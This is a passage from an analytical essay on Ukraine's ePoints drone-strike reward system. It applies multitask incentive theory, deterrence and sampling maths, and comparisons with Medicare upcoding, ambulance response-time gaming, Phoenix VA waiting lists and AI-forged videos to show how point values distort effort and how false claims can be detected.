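The unit adds effort on strikes until the reward for a bit more, b × g₁, equals the added burden, a₁, so a₁ = b × g₁. In the same way, it sets a₂ = b × g₂. In vector form, a = bg.

The organisation wants the largest difference between value and cost, f·a − |a|²/2. The reward drops out of this sum because it only passes from the organisation to the unit. Putting bg in place of a gives

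b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

This is a curve that rises and then falls as b grows. Its slope is f·g − b|g|², and the curve peaks where the slope is zero:

**b = f·g / |g|²**

The same result can be written as b = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows. The fraction corrects for scale, because when a table awards more points for the same work, each point should earn a smaller reward. The cosine measures alignment, and is 1 when the points are exactly proportional to real value and 0 when effort that raises the score adds nothing of value.

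Suppose each unit of effort is worth 3 on strikes and 4 on the road, but the table gives 5 points for strikes and none for the road. Then f = (3, 4) and g = (5, 0), so f·g is 15, |g|² is 25, and the best reward is 0.6. The unit puts 3 units of effort into strikes and none into the road, which produces a value of 9 at a cost of 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5. If the command could direct the effort itself, it would put 3 into strikes and 4 into the road, for a net gain of 12.5. The best reward for this score therefore achieves only 36% of the possible gain. Doubling the reward to 1.2 raises both value and cost to 18, which leaves no net gain.

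If the table instead gives 4 points for strikes and 3 for the road, the best reward rises to 0.96 and the net gain to about 11.5, or 92% of what is possible. Correcting the table raises the net gain far more than any change in the strength of the reward could have under the old table.

In a points system, officials set g when they write the points table and b when they decide how much money each point is worth. Under a fixed budget, multiplying every value in the table by ten changes nothing, because each point then buys a tenth as much. Only the ratios between values and the size of the budget matter. If officials know that their ratios are poor and can't improve them, the formula gives them a reason to put less money into the points system.

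Gibbons notes that this version of the model leaves out competition between tasks. In the worked case, the unit puts no effort into protecting the road only because doing so earns no reward. If the unit would have protected the road anyway, and the strikes take sorties away from that task, the right reward is lower than 0.6.

According to Gibbons, Baker also used the model to show why a measure can correlate closely with the desired result and still be a poor measure. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price both rise in an economic boom, but a manager paid on earnings may still neglect investments that only the share price reflects.

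### How the values decide the ranking

The relative values in a points table can decide which of two units comes out ahead. For example, unit A might inflict 100 infantry casualties and destroy 5 tanks in a month, while unit B inflicts 30 casualties and destroys 20 tanks. If a tank earns 40 points and a casualty earns 6, unit B leads by 980 points to 800. In Ukraine, the value of a casualty doubled from 6 points to 12 in September 2025. With that change alone, unit A leads by 1,400 points to 1,160.

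| Points per casualty | Unit A | Unit B | A's share of a budget split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 + 200 = 800 | 180 + 800 = 980 | 45% |
| 12 | 1,200 + 200 = 1,400 | 360 + 800 = 1,160 | 55% |

The two units' ranking has reversed, although neither has done anything different. With a budget of UAH 10 million, the change would move almost UAH 1 million of equipment from B to A. The units score the same when a casualty earns about 8.6 points, that is, when a tank is worth about 4.7 casualties. Whether a casualty should earn more or less than that depends on how much each target would have harmed Ukraine if the drones had not hit it.

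It is therefore unsafe to compare scores without knowing which point values produced them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander, call sign Condor, who said that the value of a tank had fallen to 8 points, while an enemy drone pilot was worth 25. Officials put a tank at 40 points both before and after that. If Condor's figure for a tank were right, unit A would lead in both rows of the table. A unit's score can also double from one month to the next only because the values changed.

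Poorly chosen point values have already affected the fighting, according to Shevko (2025) in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*. He writes that when an infantryman was worth only 3 points, some crews chased armoured personnel carriers and ignored infantry that was coming dangerously close. The value rose to 6 as a result of a heated debate at one of the monthly meetings that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, held with leading drone commanders.

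Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and officer, thought that later increases went too far. He told Shevko that an infantryman was worth up to 12 points as a target, while a skilled drone operator, a far greater threat, was worth 3.2. He also complained that crews no longer had a reason to find the air-defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft. His figure of 3.2 is hard to reconcile with the 25 points that Condor reported two months later. By April 2026 the ministry had moved towards Karpiuk's view and gave twice as many points for an operator as for an infantryman.

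### Vitaliy Deynega's criticism

Vitaliy Deynega, the founder and former head of the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, has a more basic objection. In a column for the Focus website, reported in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he asks why Ukraine keeps losing towns if its drone units have become so efficient. He argues that pilots work for points, and nobody awards points for holding the eastern town of Pokrovsk, whether by stopping Russian forces from going round its flanks or by controlling the supply routes with drones. In his view, priorities now come from the table of coefficients instead of from the commander and the situation at the front.

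Deynega also doubts that one value for a target can suit every part of the front, or that the state can supply all the drones promised in exchange for points. He calls the result "a kind of 'financial pyramid'".

His opening question proves little, since Ukraine might have lost more towns without the points. His argument about incentives does not depend on that question. It is the multitask argument, that rewarding measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones, with the defence of Pokrovsk as the unmeasured task.

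The government can reasonably reply that it has revised the values repeatedly as the fighting changed, and has added tasks other than strikes, such as supply runs by ground robots. The points also supplement central supply, as Kyiv Independent notes. Shevko reported in June 2025 that in many units only 20% of the drones came from the programme.

The 20% from central supply keeps a unit going while it guards a road, but it doesn't remove the temptation to leave. A strike still earns points and a patrol earns none, and a commander will consider that when deciding where to send the next drone.

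Adding tasks helps only where someone can count the result. A camera can film a robot delivering ammunition. Holding a town is harder to measure because it takes months and involves many units. Much of the achievement is also in deterring attacks, and no video can show a Russian advance that a drone patrol prevented. Even some strikes are too hard to document. A soldier in a drone regiment told Shevko that his unit flies missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, and that these don't count because nobody can confirm the results.

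Revisions also don't account for differences along the front, because when the ministry raises the value of a drone operator, the change applies to every unit in the programme. The ministry has not announced any power for a corps commander near Pokrovsk, for example, to double the points for watching a particular road for a week.

It is less clear that the table overrides commanders. In early 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, argued that points for infantry had drawn drones to the front line. According to Gusiev's summary in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, O'Leary said that crews hunt individual soldiers while Russian supplies 20 to 40 kilometres back go unharmed, and that nobody is responsible for protecting Ukraine's own supply routes from Russian drones.

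Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, replied that his units serve the corps commanders, who all ask for strikes on infantry. As a result, his forces hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres. He said they would need to triple in size to strike deeper. Karpiuk, who served in O'Leary's old brigade, largely agreed with O'Leary but gave technical reasons for the change. Russian jamming now blocks the usual video frequencies, so most small attack drones no longer reach the rear. Russian crews also shoot down reconnaissance drones within 15 to 20 minutes.

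If Brovdi is right, commanders still set the priorities and the points only reinforce them, but his own figures leave room for doubt. Infantry was supposed to make up 30% of his forces' targets but made up 39%. Either points for infantry or requests from corps commanders would produce such an excess, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Critics and officials disagree partly about strategy, and changing the points table cannot settle that. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky described about 50,000 Russian losses a month as the "optimal level", because it would exceed the number of reinforcements Russia could send. A table that rewards casualties fits that goal. The military analyst Michael Kofman argues in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* that killing infantry will not be enough to win, and puts more weight on strikes deeper behind the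 front. In Baker's formula, this is a disagreement about f, the real value of each task.

Deynega is therefore probably wrong if he means that commanders have lost all control of their drones. He is right that the published changes give a unit no reward for holding a particular place, and that new rows in a national table are unlikely to provide one. Letting corps commanders award some of the points on their own judgement would partly remedy this, but the army would then have to accept some of the favouritism that a formula is meant to prevent. Gibbons and Kaplan describe similar arrangements in companies, where managers use their judgement to decide how much each formal measure counts.

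### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A measure can also be unfair when nobody is trying to raise their score on it. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. Programs of this type affected millions of people.

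Among Black and White patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

This happened because the program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Cost is convenient because bills already record it, and care for sicker people usually costs more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness, and even perfect predictions of their costs could underestimate their need.

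Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. Removing it would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In an invented example, two patients are each predicted to cost $8,000 next year. One has two chronic illnesses and sees a doctor whenever necessary, while the other has five and often goes without treatment. A program that predicts cost ranks them equally, but one that predicts the number of active illnesses puts the second patient first. The illness count still needs checking as a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

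Past kills can similarly mislead an army that treats them as a sign of how well a unit would use more drones. A skilled unit with few drones looks weak, just as a sick patient with little access to care looks healthy. A pilot told Shevko that a unit without the starting equipment will "never catch up", however talented it is. The mistake starts with the measure, and how it feeds back into later results depends on the allocation rule.

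### Checks before adopting a measure

An organisation can catch many of these problems before it attaches a reward to a metric. The following checks need little more than past records and a few honest conversations.

1. Describe the wanted result without mentioning the measure, and list every task that contributes to it, including those that will earn nothing. Record how many hours or sorties each task takes now. Without that baseline, it will be hard to show later that effort has moved.

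2. Look for an unpaid task whose failure would ruin the result. If there is one and nobody can measure it, set a minimum by order, give the task to a separate unit with its own supplies, or keep the reward small.

3. Ask the people who will be scored how they would raise their score by a fifth within a month. If most of the answers would do nothing for the real goal, choose another measure. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest, in what they call a more speculative argument, that people may do better with imperfect measures they helped to develop than with seemingly perfect ones imposed from outside. Units will also argue for values that suit them, so the organisation should hear from those that stand to lose as well.

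4. Recalculate an earlier period's scores with each important value halved and then doubled. Where units change places, as A and B did, officials should be able to defend the chosen value with an argument about its military or social worth.

5. Repeat the comparison that exposed the health program. Take units with the same score and compare them on something the score leaves out, such as supply trucks lost on the roads they guard. If one kind of unit does consistently better or worse at the same score, the measure probably favours one of them.

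6. Award the points for a few months with no reward attached. This shows how much scores vary by chance and which units lead merely because of where they are posted. If scores jump once the rewards begin, find out whether people are working harder, reporting more or neglecting something else.

7. Decide who may change a value, on what evidence and how quickly, and keep a dated copy of every version of the table. Where conditions differ between regions, decide also whether a local commander may depart from the national values, and who will review the departures.

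## Checking claims and finding manipulation

Even a carefully chosen points table works badly if the claims it scores are wrong. A unit may report a result that never happened or one that is real but worthless, or it may leave out whatever would count against it. Two units may also claim the same real result.

These problems need different checks. Studying a claim's video closely helps mainly against invented results. To find a double claim, the checker has to compare claims with each other. To recognise a worthless strike, the checker needs to know the target's condition beforehand. A missing report leaves nothing to inspect, so the checker needs a list of attempts kept by someone outside the unit.

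### Invented results

ePoints guards against invented strikes mainly by requiring two videos. According to Shevko, one shows the attacking drone's view of its approach, and the other is filmed at the same time by a reconnaissance drone. The attacking drone's video usually cuts out on impact, so it does not show the outcome. The Washington Post describes one such pair from April 2026, in which a surveillance drone showed a soldier lying motionless after the first video had ended. The newspaper could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

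The rule also rejects some true claims. Denys N., a drone pilot, told Shevko that one of the two videos is often missing. The attacking drone's signal may fail just before impact, or the reconnaissance drone may be busy correcting artillery fire. A stricter rule would reject more false claims but also more true ones, and it would tie up reconnaissance drones that could be looking for the next target.

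Two videos are also little use if nobody compares them properly with the claim. In December 2024 one Ukrainian brigade claimed more destroyed targets than the country's best-known drone units. The figures affected how many drones every unit received, and neighbouring units that knew the area doubted them. The Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov investigated the dispute in *Destruction rating*. The database recorded one Russian soldier's death several times. It also listed two four-man assault groups as killed, although the video showed otherwise, and an armoured vehicle as destroyed when it had not been hit.

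After a reassessment, the brigade lost 300 points and its ranking changed slightly. Butusov calls these errors, not fraud, and says the brigade had inflicted heavy losses. He does not name the brigade, so outsiders cannot check his account. But he supports the rating and says he once proposed the idea, so he has little reason to exaggerate its faults.

According to Butusov, the central check in Kyiv failed because control over the distribution of drones had just passed from Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, to the President's Office, and it was unclear whom the verification team answered to. The discrepancies went unnoticed until the neighbours complained. In April 2026, Fedorov described every strike in the data as backed by video (*More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, 2026). Requiring video is useful, but the brigade's false entries had video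 too.

Russian sources have made much more serious allegations. Telegram channels and automated accounts on X spread a video presented as a journalistic investigation, which claimed that Ukrainian soldiers uploaded old or AI-generated strike videos to DELTA, sold their drones and used the points to order more. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found that the video had no named authors and offered no evidence. It also found that the marketplace where soldiers supposedly bought the footage had no working website, and that the story first appeared on a Telegram channel impersonating a Ukrainian brigade. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has an interest in the matter, but others can check these specific findings. They discredit this story but don't prove that no unit has ever submitted a fake. Soldiers do sometimes invent results for rewards,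 as Colombia's false combat kills show, but there is no comparable independent evidence of fabricated videos in ePoints.

### Double claims and worthless strikes

Disputes over real strikes are better documented. Dymytro, the soldier who complained to the BBC about units claiming each other's hits, also said that some units attacked Russian vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. He is one soldier who strongly objects to the scheme, so his complaint shows that such things happen but not how often.

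Double claims can arise without dishonesty. Artillery, mortars and several drones may attack the same target within minutes, and each crew may believe that it made the decisive hit. Units also sometimes offer each other the credit. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, said his unit and another brigade destroyed three vehicles together. Credit for one was contested, and each commander insisted that the other take it because the other's unit needed the drones more.

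Cash payments seem to encourage false claims on the Russian side too. Dmitry Mishov, a Russian air force lieutenant who fled the war, told the BBC that the military "destroyed" the same tank several times to collect payments, according to Mind.ua's *russians overstate the number of destroyed vehicles for the sake of payments*. This is again one man's account, and he had broken with the army he was describing.

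Software can find many double claims by looking for strikes of the same type that are close together in time and place, but the army still needs a rule for who gets the credit. Suppose one unit damages a tank, which earns 20 points, and another then destroys it, which earns 40. If both receive the full value, the army awards 60 points for one tank. If the second unit receives only the difference, the total stays at 40, and neither unit can gain more than 20 points by disputing the order of events.

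The same rule removes part of the reward for attacking a disabled vehicle. Some reward should remain because the Russians may tow away and repair an abandoned tank, and a second strike prevents that. If the tank has already burned out, a second strike achieves nothing. Video of the attack alone may not show whether the tank had already burned out, so the analyst needs earlier footage of the same spot.

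After the December dispute, the verification team opened strike reports to neighbouring units. Neighbours make good checkers because they know the ground and lose drones if someone else's false claim succeeds. They also gain if an honest claim fails, so someone with no stake has to decide. Butusov points out that units may also compete for targets if they can see each other's results. He suggests separate rankings for drone units that support their own brigade's troops and units that operate across many brigades' areas.

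### Results that nobody reports

Unreported misses make the data on drones less reliable, but it is more worrying that units could withhold footage of attacks that may have been unlawful. Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, write in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that it was unclear from published accounts whether units must submit all their footage. Their main argument is that the video requirement encourages lawful conduct by creating a record for later review. That record is much less useful if the unit under review chooses what goes into it.

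The ministry would have to start from records other than the submitted claims, such as flight logs or the number of drones delivered, because examining the claims more closely would not help here, even if the analysts made no mistakes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that DELTA also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If the ministry stored enough of these streams, reviewers could pick some at random and check what happened in each attack, including those for which nobody claimed points.

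### How likely detection has to be

A false claim is no longer worth making when the chance and size of the penalty outweigh the gain. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to would-be offenders in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Let G be the points that a false claim earns if it succeeds, F the penalty if checkers catch it, and p the chance that they do. A caught claim earns nothing and costs the unit F, so the average gain from making one is

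(1 − p) × G − p × F.

This is negative when p × (G + F) is larger than G. A false claim therefore loses points on average if

**p > G / (G + F)**.

In this example, G is 12 points, the reported value of a Russian soldier, and the penalty is an invented 120. False claims lose points on average only if p, the share that checkers catch, exceeds 12 ÷ 132, or about 9%. If checkers catch 5%, each false claim gains an average of 5.4 points. If they catch 15%, each loses an average of 7.8.

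The penalty for a false claim needs to increase with the points claimed. The table uses the point values officials have given to journalists, on the assumption that capturing a soldier still earns ten times as many points as killing one.

| False claim | Points gained | Chance needed with a penalty of 120 | Chance needed with a penalty of ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 12 | 9% | 9% |
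| Tank destroyed | 40 | 25% | 9% |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | 50 | 29% | 9% |
| Soldier captured | 120 | 50% | 9% |

If checkers only cancel the points for a false claim, F is zero and the formula requires p to be greater than 100%. A unit that gets caught is then no worse off than if it had not made the claim. Butusov's account suggests that the brigade's 300 points were a correction of this kind, although the embarrassment may also have been a penalty.

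The formula assumes that the unit cares only about its average number of points and has no conscience, fear of scandal or aversion to risk. These would lower the detection rate needed. It also assumes that inventing a claim takes no effort, that the unit knows roughly how likely detection is, and that each claim is caught or missed independently of the others. If finding one false claim leads analysts to reopen the unit's whole record, the formula underestimates the risk of cheating.

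Other assumptions have the opposite effect and overstate how well the penalty deters lying. One is that the army can collect the penalty, but a unit with 30 points in its account cannot lose 120. Another is that the person who lies feels the loss, but a pilot whose false claim wins praise in March may have moved to another unit by the time the penalty arrives in June.

The chance of catching a false claim is also lower than the chance of checking it. If checkers recognise 60% of the false claims they examine, they have to examine at least 15% of all claims to catch 9% of the false ones. ePoints analysts look at every claim, so their chance of catching a false one depends entirely on how reliably they recognise it. The ministry could measure this by adding known false claims to the queue and counting how many the analysts accept.

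Heavy penalties can discourage honest units from reporting. Suppose checkers wrongly reject a share q of genuine claims, and the unit loses its 12 points and another 120 each time. An honest claim is then worth 12 − 132q points on average. At an error rate of 2% that is about 9.4 points, and above about 9% an honest unit would do better not to report at all. It is therefore safer to cancel the points when the evidence is weak or mistaken, and to keep the penalty for claims shown to be dishonest. Such a rule would rely heavily on Butusov's distinction between errors and fraud.

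### What a random sample shows

An organisation that cannot recheck everything can recheck a random sample of the claims it has accepted. Suppose reviewers draw 300 and find none that are false. If the true share of false claims is r, the chance of this happening is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of claims are false, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is just under 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the false-claim rate. When reviewers find no false claims, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this bound. If they find one false claim in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

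The ministry counted 200,218 confirmed hits under the programme in June 2026, so a clean sample of 300, which puts the upper bound at 1%, would still be compatible with about 2,000 false ones. It would also be weak evidence about any single unit. If one unit had made 50 false claims and all the other claims were true, the sample would have only about a 7% chance of including a false one.

It makes sense to draw two samples of claims. A random sample can be used to estimate how common false claims are. A targeted sample covers very large claims, sudden jumps in a unit's score and cases that neighbours dispute. The targeted sample should find more problems per hour of work, but treating its results as random would make the whole system look worse than it is.

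The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every false claim they check. If they miss half, the true upper bound is about 2%. Reviewing a sample of accepted claims cannot reveal withheld footage.

### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Repeated small exaggerations can cost more than outright fabrications. The most expensive example may be Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which private insurers provide coverage. The government pays an insurer a monthly sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the illnesses in the member's records. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them.

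In a hypothetical case, an insurer receives $1,000 a month for a member with a risk score of 1.0. Recording a new illness that adds 0.2 to the score raises the payment by $200 a month, whether or not anyone treats the illness. The insurer can find such illnesses by sending nurses to members' homes or reviewing old medical files. In traditional Medicare, where the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, diagnoses matter less for payment and doctors record fewer of them.

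People who choose private Medicare plans may be healthier or sicker to begin with than people in traditional Medicare, so comparing the two groups' records would not show how much of the difference comes from recording. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton instead looked at everyone on Medicare in a county together. When people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, the health of the county's older population does not change. If the county's average risk score still rises, the private plans must be recording more illness for the same people.

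Suppose a county's average score would be 1.00 under traditional Medicare, and private plans record scores 10% higher. With 20% of people in private plans, the average is 1.02. If their share grows to 40%, the average becomes 1.04. Dividing the rise of 0.02 by the 0.20 increase in the plans' share gives the 10% difference. Geruso and Layton used the rapid growth of private plans between 2006 and 2011, which varied considerably between counties. They also used the fact that each year's score depends on the previous year's diagnoses, so an effect of recording should appear with a delay.

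Private plans produced risk scores an estimated 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which makes sense because doctors write the diagnoses.

This method detects inflation without examining patients' files, so it cannot show which diagnoses were false. Some of the extra diagnoses were surely correct, since traditional Medicare gives doctors little reason to list every illness. The government still overpays for the correct ones, because it sets payment rates from the spending and records of people in traditional Medicare, whose illnesses are recorded less fully.

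The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on these payments. In March 2025 it estimated that Medicare would spend $84 billion (20%) more that year on people in private plans than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion to more intensive recording, even after a 5.9% cut that the government applies to all private plans' scores. Most of the rest came from members who cost less than their scores predicted. MedPAC's March 2026 estimate of the total was lower, at about $76 billion (14%). By then the government had finished phasing in a revised formula that no longer pays extra for many of the diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. Insurers dispute MedPAC's method.

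Federal auditors check the diagnoses against medical files, but for years their audits did little to deter exaggeration. An audit that examines 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members has a 0.4% chance of reaching any given member. If the insurer only repays the money for the errors found, F is zero and exaggeration remains profitable. A 2023 rule therefore let the government extrapolate by applying the sample's error rate to everyone covered by the contract. If the files don't support 5% of the payments in the sample and the contract is worth $1 billion, the insurer owes $50 million instead of the small sum found in 200 files.

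In May 2025 the government announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, about 550 instead of about 60, and increase its team of medical coders from 40 to around 2,000. That September, in a case brought by the insurer Humana, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule on procedural grounds, because the government had changed its justification for part of the rule without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The government appealed in November, so the rule, which was the audits' most powerful tool, was still in doubt at the start of 2026.

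The False Claims Act offers a stronger penalty, because courts can order a company to pay three times the government's loss, plus fines. A company that repays three times its gain loses twice that gain overall, so F is 2G and p must exceed one third. But these cases are hard to prove. The government accused UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in the programme, of searching patients' files for diagnoses to add while leaving in place others that the same files did not support. That would be a case of leaving unfavourable results unreported. In March 2025 a court-appointed special master recommended ruling for UnitedHealth, finding that the government had not produced enough evidence. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, another large insurer and healthcare provider, agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses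 to records after patients' visits.

### Ambulances just under eight minutes

A set of records can show manipulation even when each record looks normal. In England, ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and this target weighed heavily in their star ratings. Some trusts altered the recorded times. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, examined the distribution of the times. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

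If ambulance response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls around the eight-minute limit should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases, because nothing about roads or traffic changes at exactly eight minutes. In some trusts, the records instead showed a tall spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. Bevan and Hood report evidence that about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

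In an invented example, a trust answers 2,000 urgent calls and reaches 1,460 in time, or 73%, which misses the target. From the rest of the curve, an inspector expects about 60 calls with response times between 7:50 and 7:59 and about 330 in the following minute. The records show 110 and 280. The 50 extra calls before the eight-minute limit match the 50 missing after it, and changing those 50 records is enough to raise the trust's recorded rate to 75.5% and meet the target.

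The spike could have appeared because staff falsified the times, or because dispatchers sent closer ambulances to calls that were approaching the limit, so that more were reached within it. An inspector can distinguish the two by comparing the recorded times with ones that the trust's staff did not enter, such as those from the telephone system or a vehicle's tracking device.

The trusts also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening, and Bevan and Hood report that the share of calls in the top category varied about fivefold. Starting the clock a minute late shortens every recorded time by a minute and leaves no spike in the distribution. A smooth distribution is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, and inspectors also have to look at how each trust defines the start time and the top category.

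The same test could be useful for ePoints wherever a threshold changes the reward. If the ministry awarded more points for strikes beyond a certain distance, it should look for a cluster of claims just past that distance.

### Hidden waiting lists in Phoenix

In the American case, the missing records mattered more than the altered ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, wanted new patients to have an appointment within 14 days. Waiting times counted in senior managers' appraisals, which affected their bonuses and pay. At the hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, staff left many veterans off the official electronic waiting list, so the official waiting times did not include theirs.

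The department's managers knew about such practices. In a 2010 memo, William Schoenhard, a senior official in its health service, listed ways in which clinics made their waits look shorter and told them to stop. The practices continued, and the scandal broke in April 2014 after Sam Foote, a doctor who had recently retired from the Phoenix hospital, took his allegations to investigators, Congress and the press.

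The department's inspector general published an interim report that May. Investigators checked the official list against other records, including enrolment requests and printed screenshots of appointment requests, and found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the list. They also took a statistical sample of 226 veterans and worked out how long each had actually waited for a first appointment.

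| | Phoenix's reported figures | Inspector general's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

With 226 cases, the margin of error on the 84% is about 5 percentage points either way, so chance could not explain a 41-point gap. This modest sample was enough to show the official figures were badly wrong. A sample drawn only from the official list would have missed the veterans whom staff had kept off it.

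In the final report in August, the inspector general could not conclude that delays had caused veterans' deaths, which some early press reports had suggested, but did find patients whom the delays had harmed. In a national audit in June, the department had found that 13% of the schedulers interviewed had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The department concluded that the 14-day target had been unattainable given demand and staffing, and dropped it from managers' performance plans.

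Foote's role shows that statistics are not the only way to find gaming. People who work inside the system often know about it years before it shows up in the figures. In December 2024, neighbouring units, rather than the verification team, were the first to question the Ukrainian brigade's claims. An organisation loses the check that takes the least effort if it punishes such people or gives them nobody to report to.

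### Automated video checking

The growing number of claims gives Ukraine a reason to automate verification. Confirmed hits in DELTA almost doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. If an analyst needed five minutes to check each one, June's hits would take almost 17,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 100 people. Checking the claims that analysts rejected would take additional time.

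Software in DELTA already recognises Russian equipment in live video. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports that it takes 2.2 seconds on average and is 70% accurate. This software looks for targets and does not judge claims. Judging claims is harder because, even if the software labels a tank correctly, someone still has to establish that the strike destroyed it, that it was not already a wreck and that the right unit is claiming it. An accuracy of 70% may be good enough to draw an operator's attention to a possible target. With the same error rate in awarding points, software would get about 2,000 of June's 6,700 daily hits wrong.

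The programme's data may lead to better software, and Fedorov said in April 2026 that they were already helping to train AI models. But the data include the analysts' mistakes. If analysts have often accepted damaged vehicles as destroyed, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same.

Video can also be forged. From June to August 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation that maps the war, counted at least 35 Russian videos that it suspected had been altered with AI. They showed soldiers raising flags in settlements that Russia had not captured. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), commercial detection software identified at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. It is not certain that the rest were altered, so these figures do not measure the software's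 accuracy. But ISW says that detectors sometimes miss changes that a trained observer can clearly see.

Those changes are often crude. In a video from the settlement of Bilyi Kolodiaz, the soldier vanished for no reason, followed by his flag. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that one researcher compared the scene with a satellite image and calculated that the man was 3 metres wide. According to ISW, forgers use quick cuts and zooms to give viewers less time to notice such mistakes.

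ISW found that the locations in these videos usually matched the claims, because the forgers had added soldiers and flags to real drone footage. Checking the location would therefore not have exposed the forgeries. A system that accepted a strike because its coordinates and landscape were right could be fooled in the same way. The two-video rule gives ePoints some protection, because a forger would have to make both views agree in every detail. Requiring the original, uncut files would make forgery harder still.

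Some of the Russian forgeries may have been meant for superiors as well as the public. ISW thinks some units may have used them to claim they had met the Kremlin's deadlines. A pro-war Russian channel quoted by The Insider said a commander had long hidden lost ground by sending flag videos up the chain of command, until one showed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. The channel did not provide the video. A source cited by ISW claimed that a Russian general had dismissed the commander of the regiment credited with taking Bilyi Kolodiaz. These stories are weakly sourced, but a points system creates the same motive to deceive superiors.

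*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, gives further reason for caution. It tested detection software on fakes that people had come across online rather than on examples made in a laboratory. Leading open-source detectors performed only about half as well on video as they had on earlier test sets. Commercial products did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

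Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of 6,700 daily claims (67) are fake, and the software flags 80% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine claims. It will flag about 54 fakes and 332 genuine claims, so only about one flagged claim in seven is fake. It will miss the other 13 fakes.

Rejecting every flagged claim automatically would therefore penalise far more honest units than dishonest ones. An analyst should review each flagged claim, along with a random sample of those the software passed, because checking that sample is the only way to find out what the software misses. In some of these reviews, the analyst should not know what the software decided, because someone who has seen 300 correct results in a row is likely to trust the next one without watching the video to the end.

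## Turning scores into equipment, money or other rewards

Once analysts have confirmed a unit's claims, an allocation rule determines what its points will buy. Most systems use one of four rules, or a mixture of them:

- A fixed price gives every point the same value in money.
- A budget share divides a set sum in proportion to points.
- A threshold gives the same reward to every unit that reaches a certain score.
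- A tournament gives prizes to the units with the highest scores.

The table applies all four to the figures Petrov reported for May, when Ukrainian units earned a total of 914,101 points. It assumes a budget of UAH 5 billion, about what units order in a month. The threshold, the prizes and the unit with 2,000 points are invented.

| Rule | Terms | Top unit (101,074 points) | Runner-up (66,718 points) | Small unit (2,000 points) |
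|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | UAH 5,470 per point | 553 million | 365 million | 11 million |
| Budget share | UAH 5 billion × points ÷ 914,101 | 553 million | 365 million | 11 million |
| Threshold | UAH 20 million for 2,000 points or more | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Tournament | UAH 500 million for each of the top ten | 500 million | 500 million | 0 |

The fixed price and the budget share give the same result here only because the fixed price, 5,470, is the budget divided by May's points. If the total number of points doubled in June, the state would pay UAH 10 billion under the fixed price, while under the budget share each point would be worth half as much, as in the mine-clearing army.

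A fixed price gives every unit the same reason to earn one more point, whatever its rank, and a neighbour's success costs it nothing. Under a budget share, each unit's points slightly reduce the value of everyone's points, including its own. If B is the budget, T the total number of points and s the unit's share of them, one more point brings the unit about

(B ÷ T) × (1 − s),

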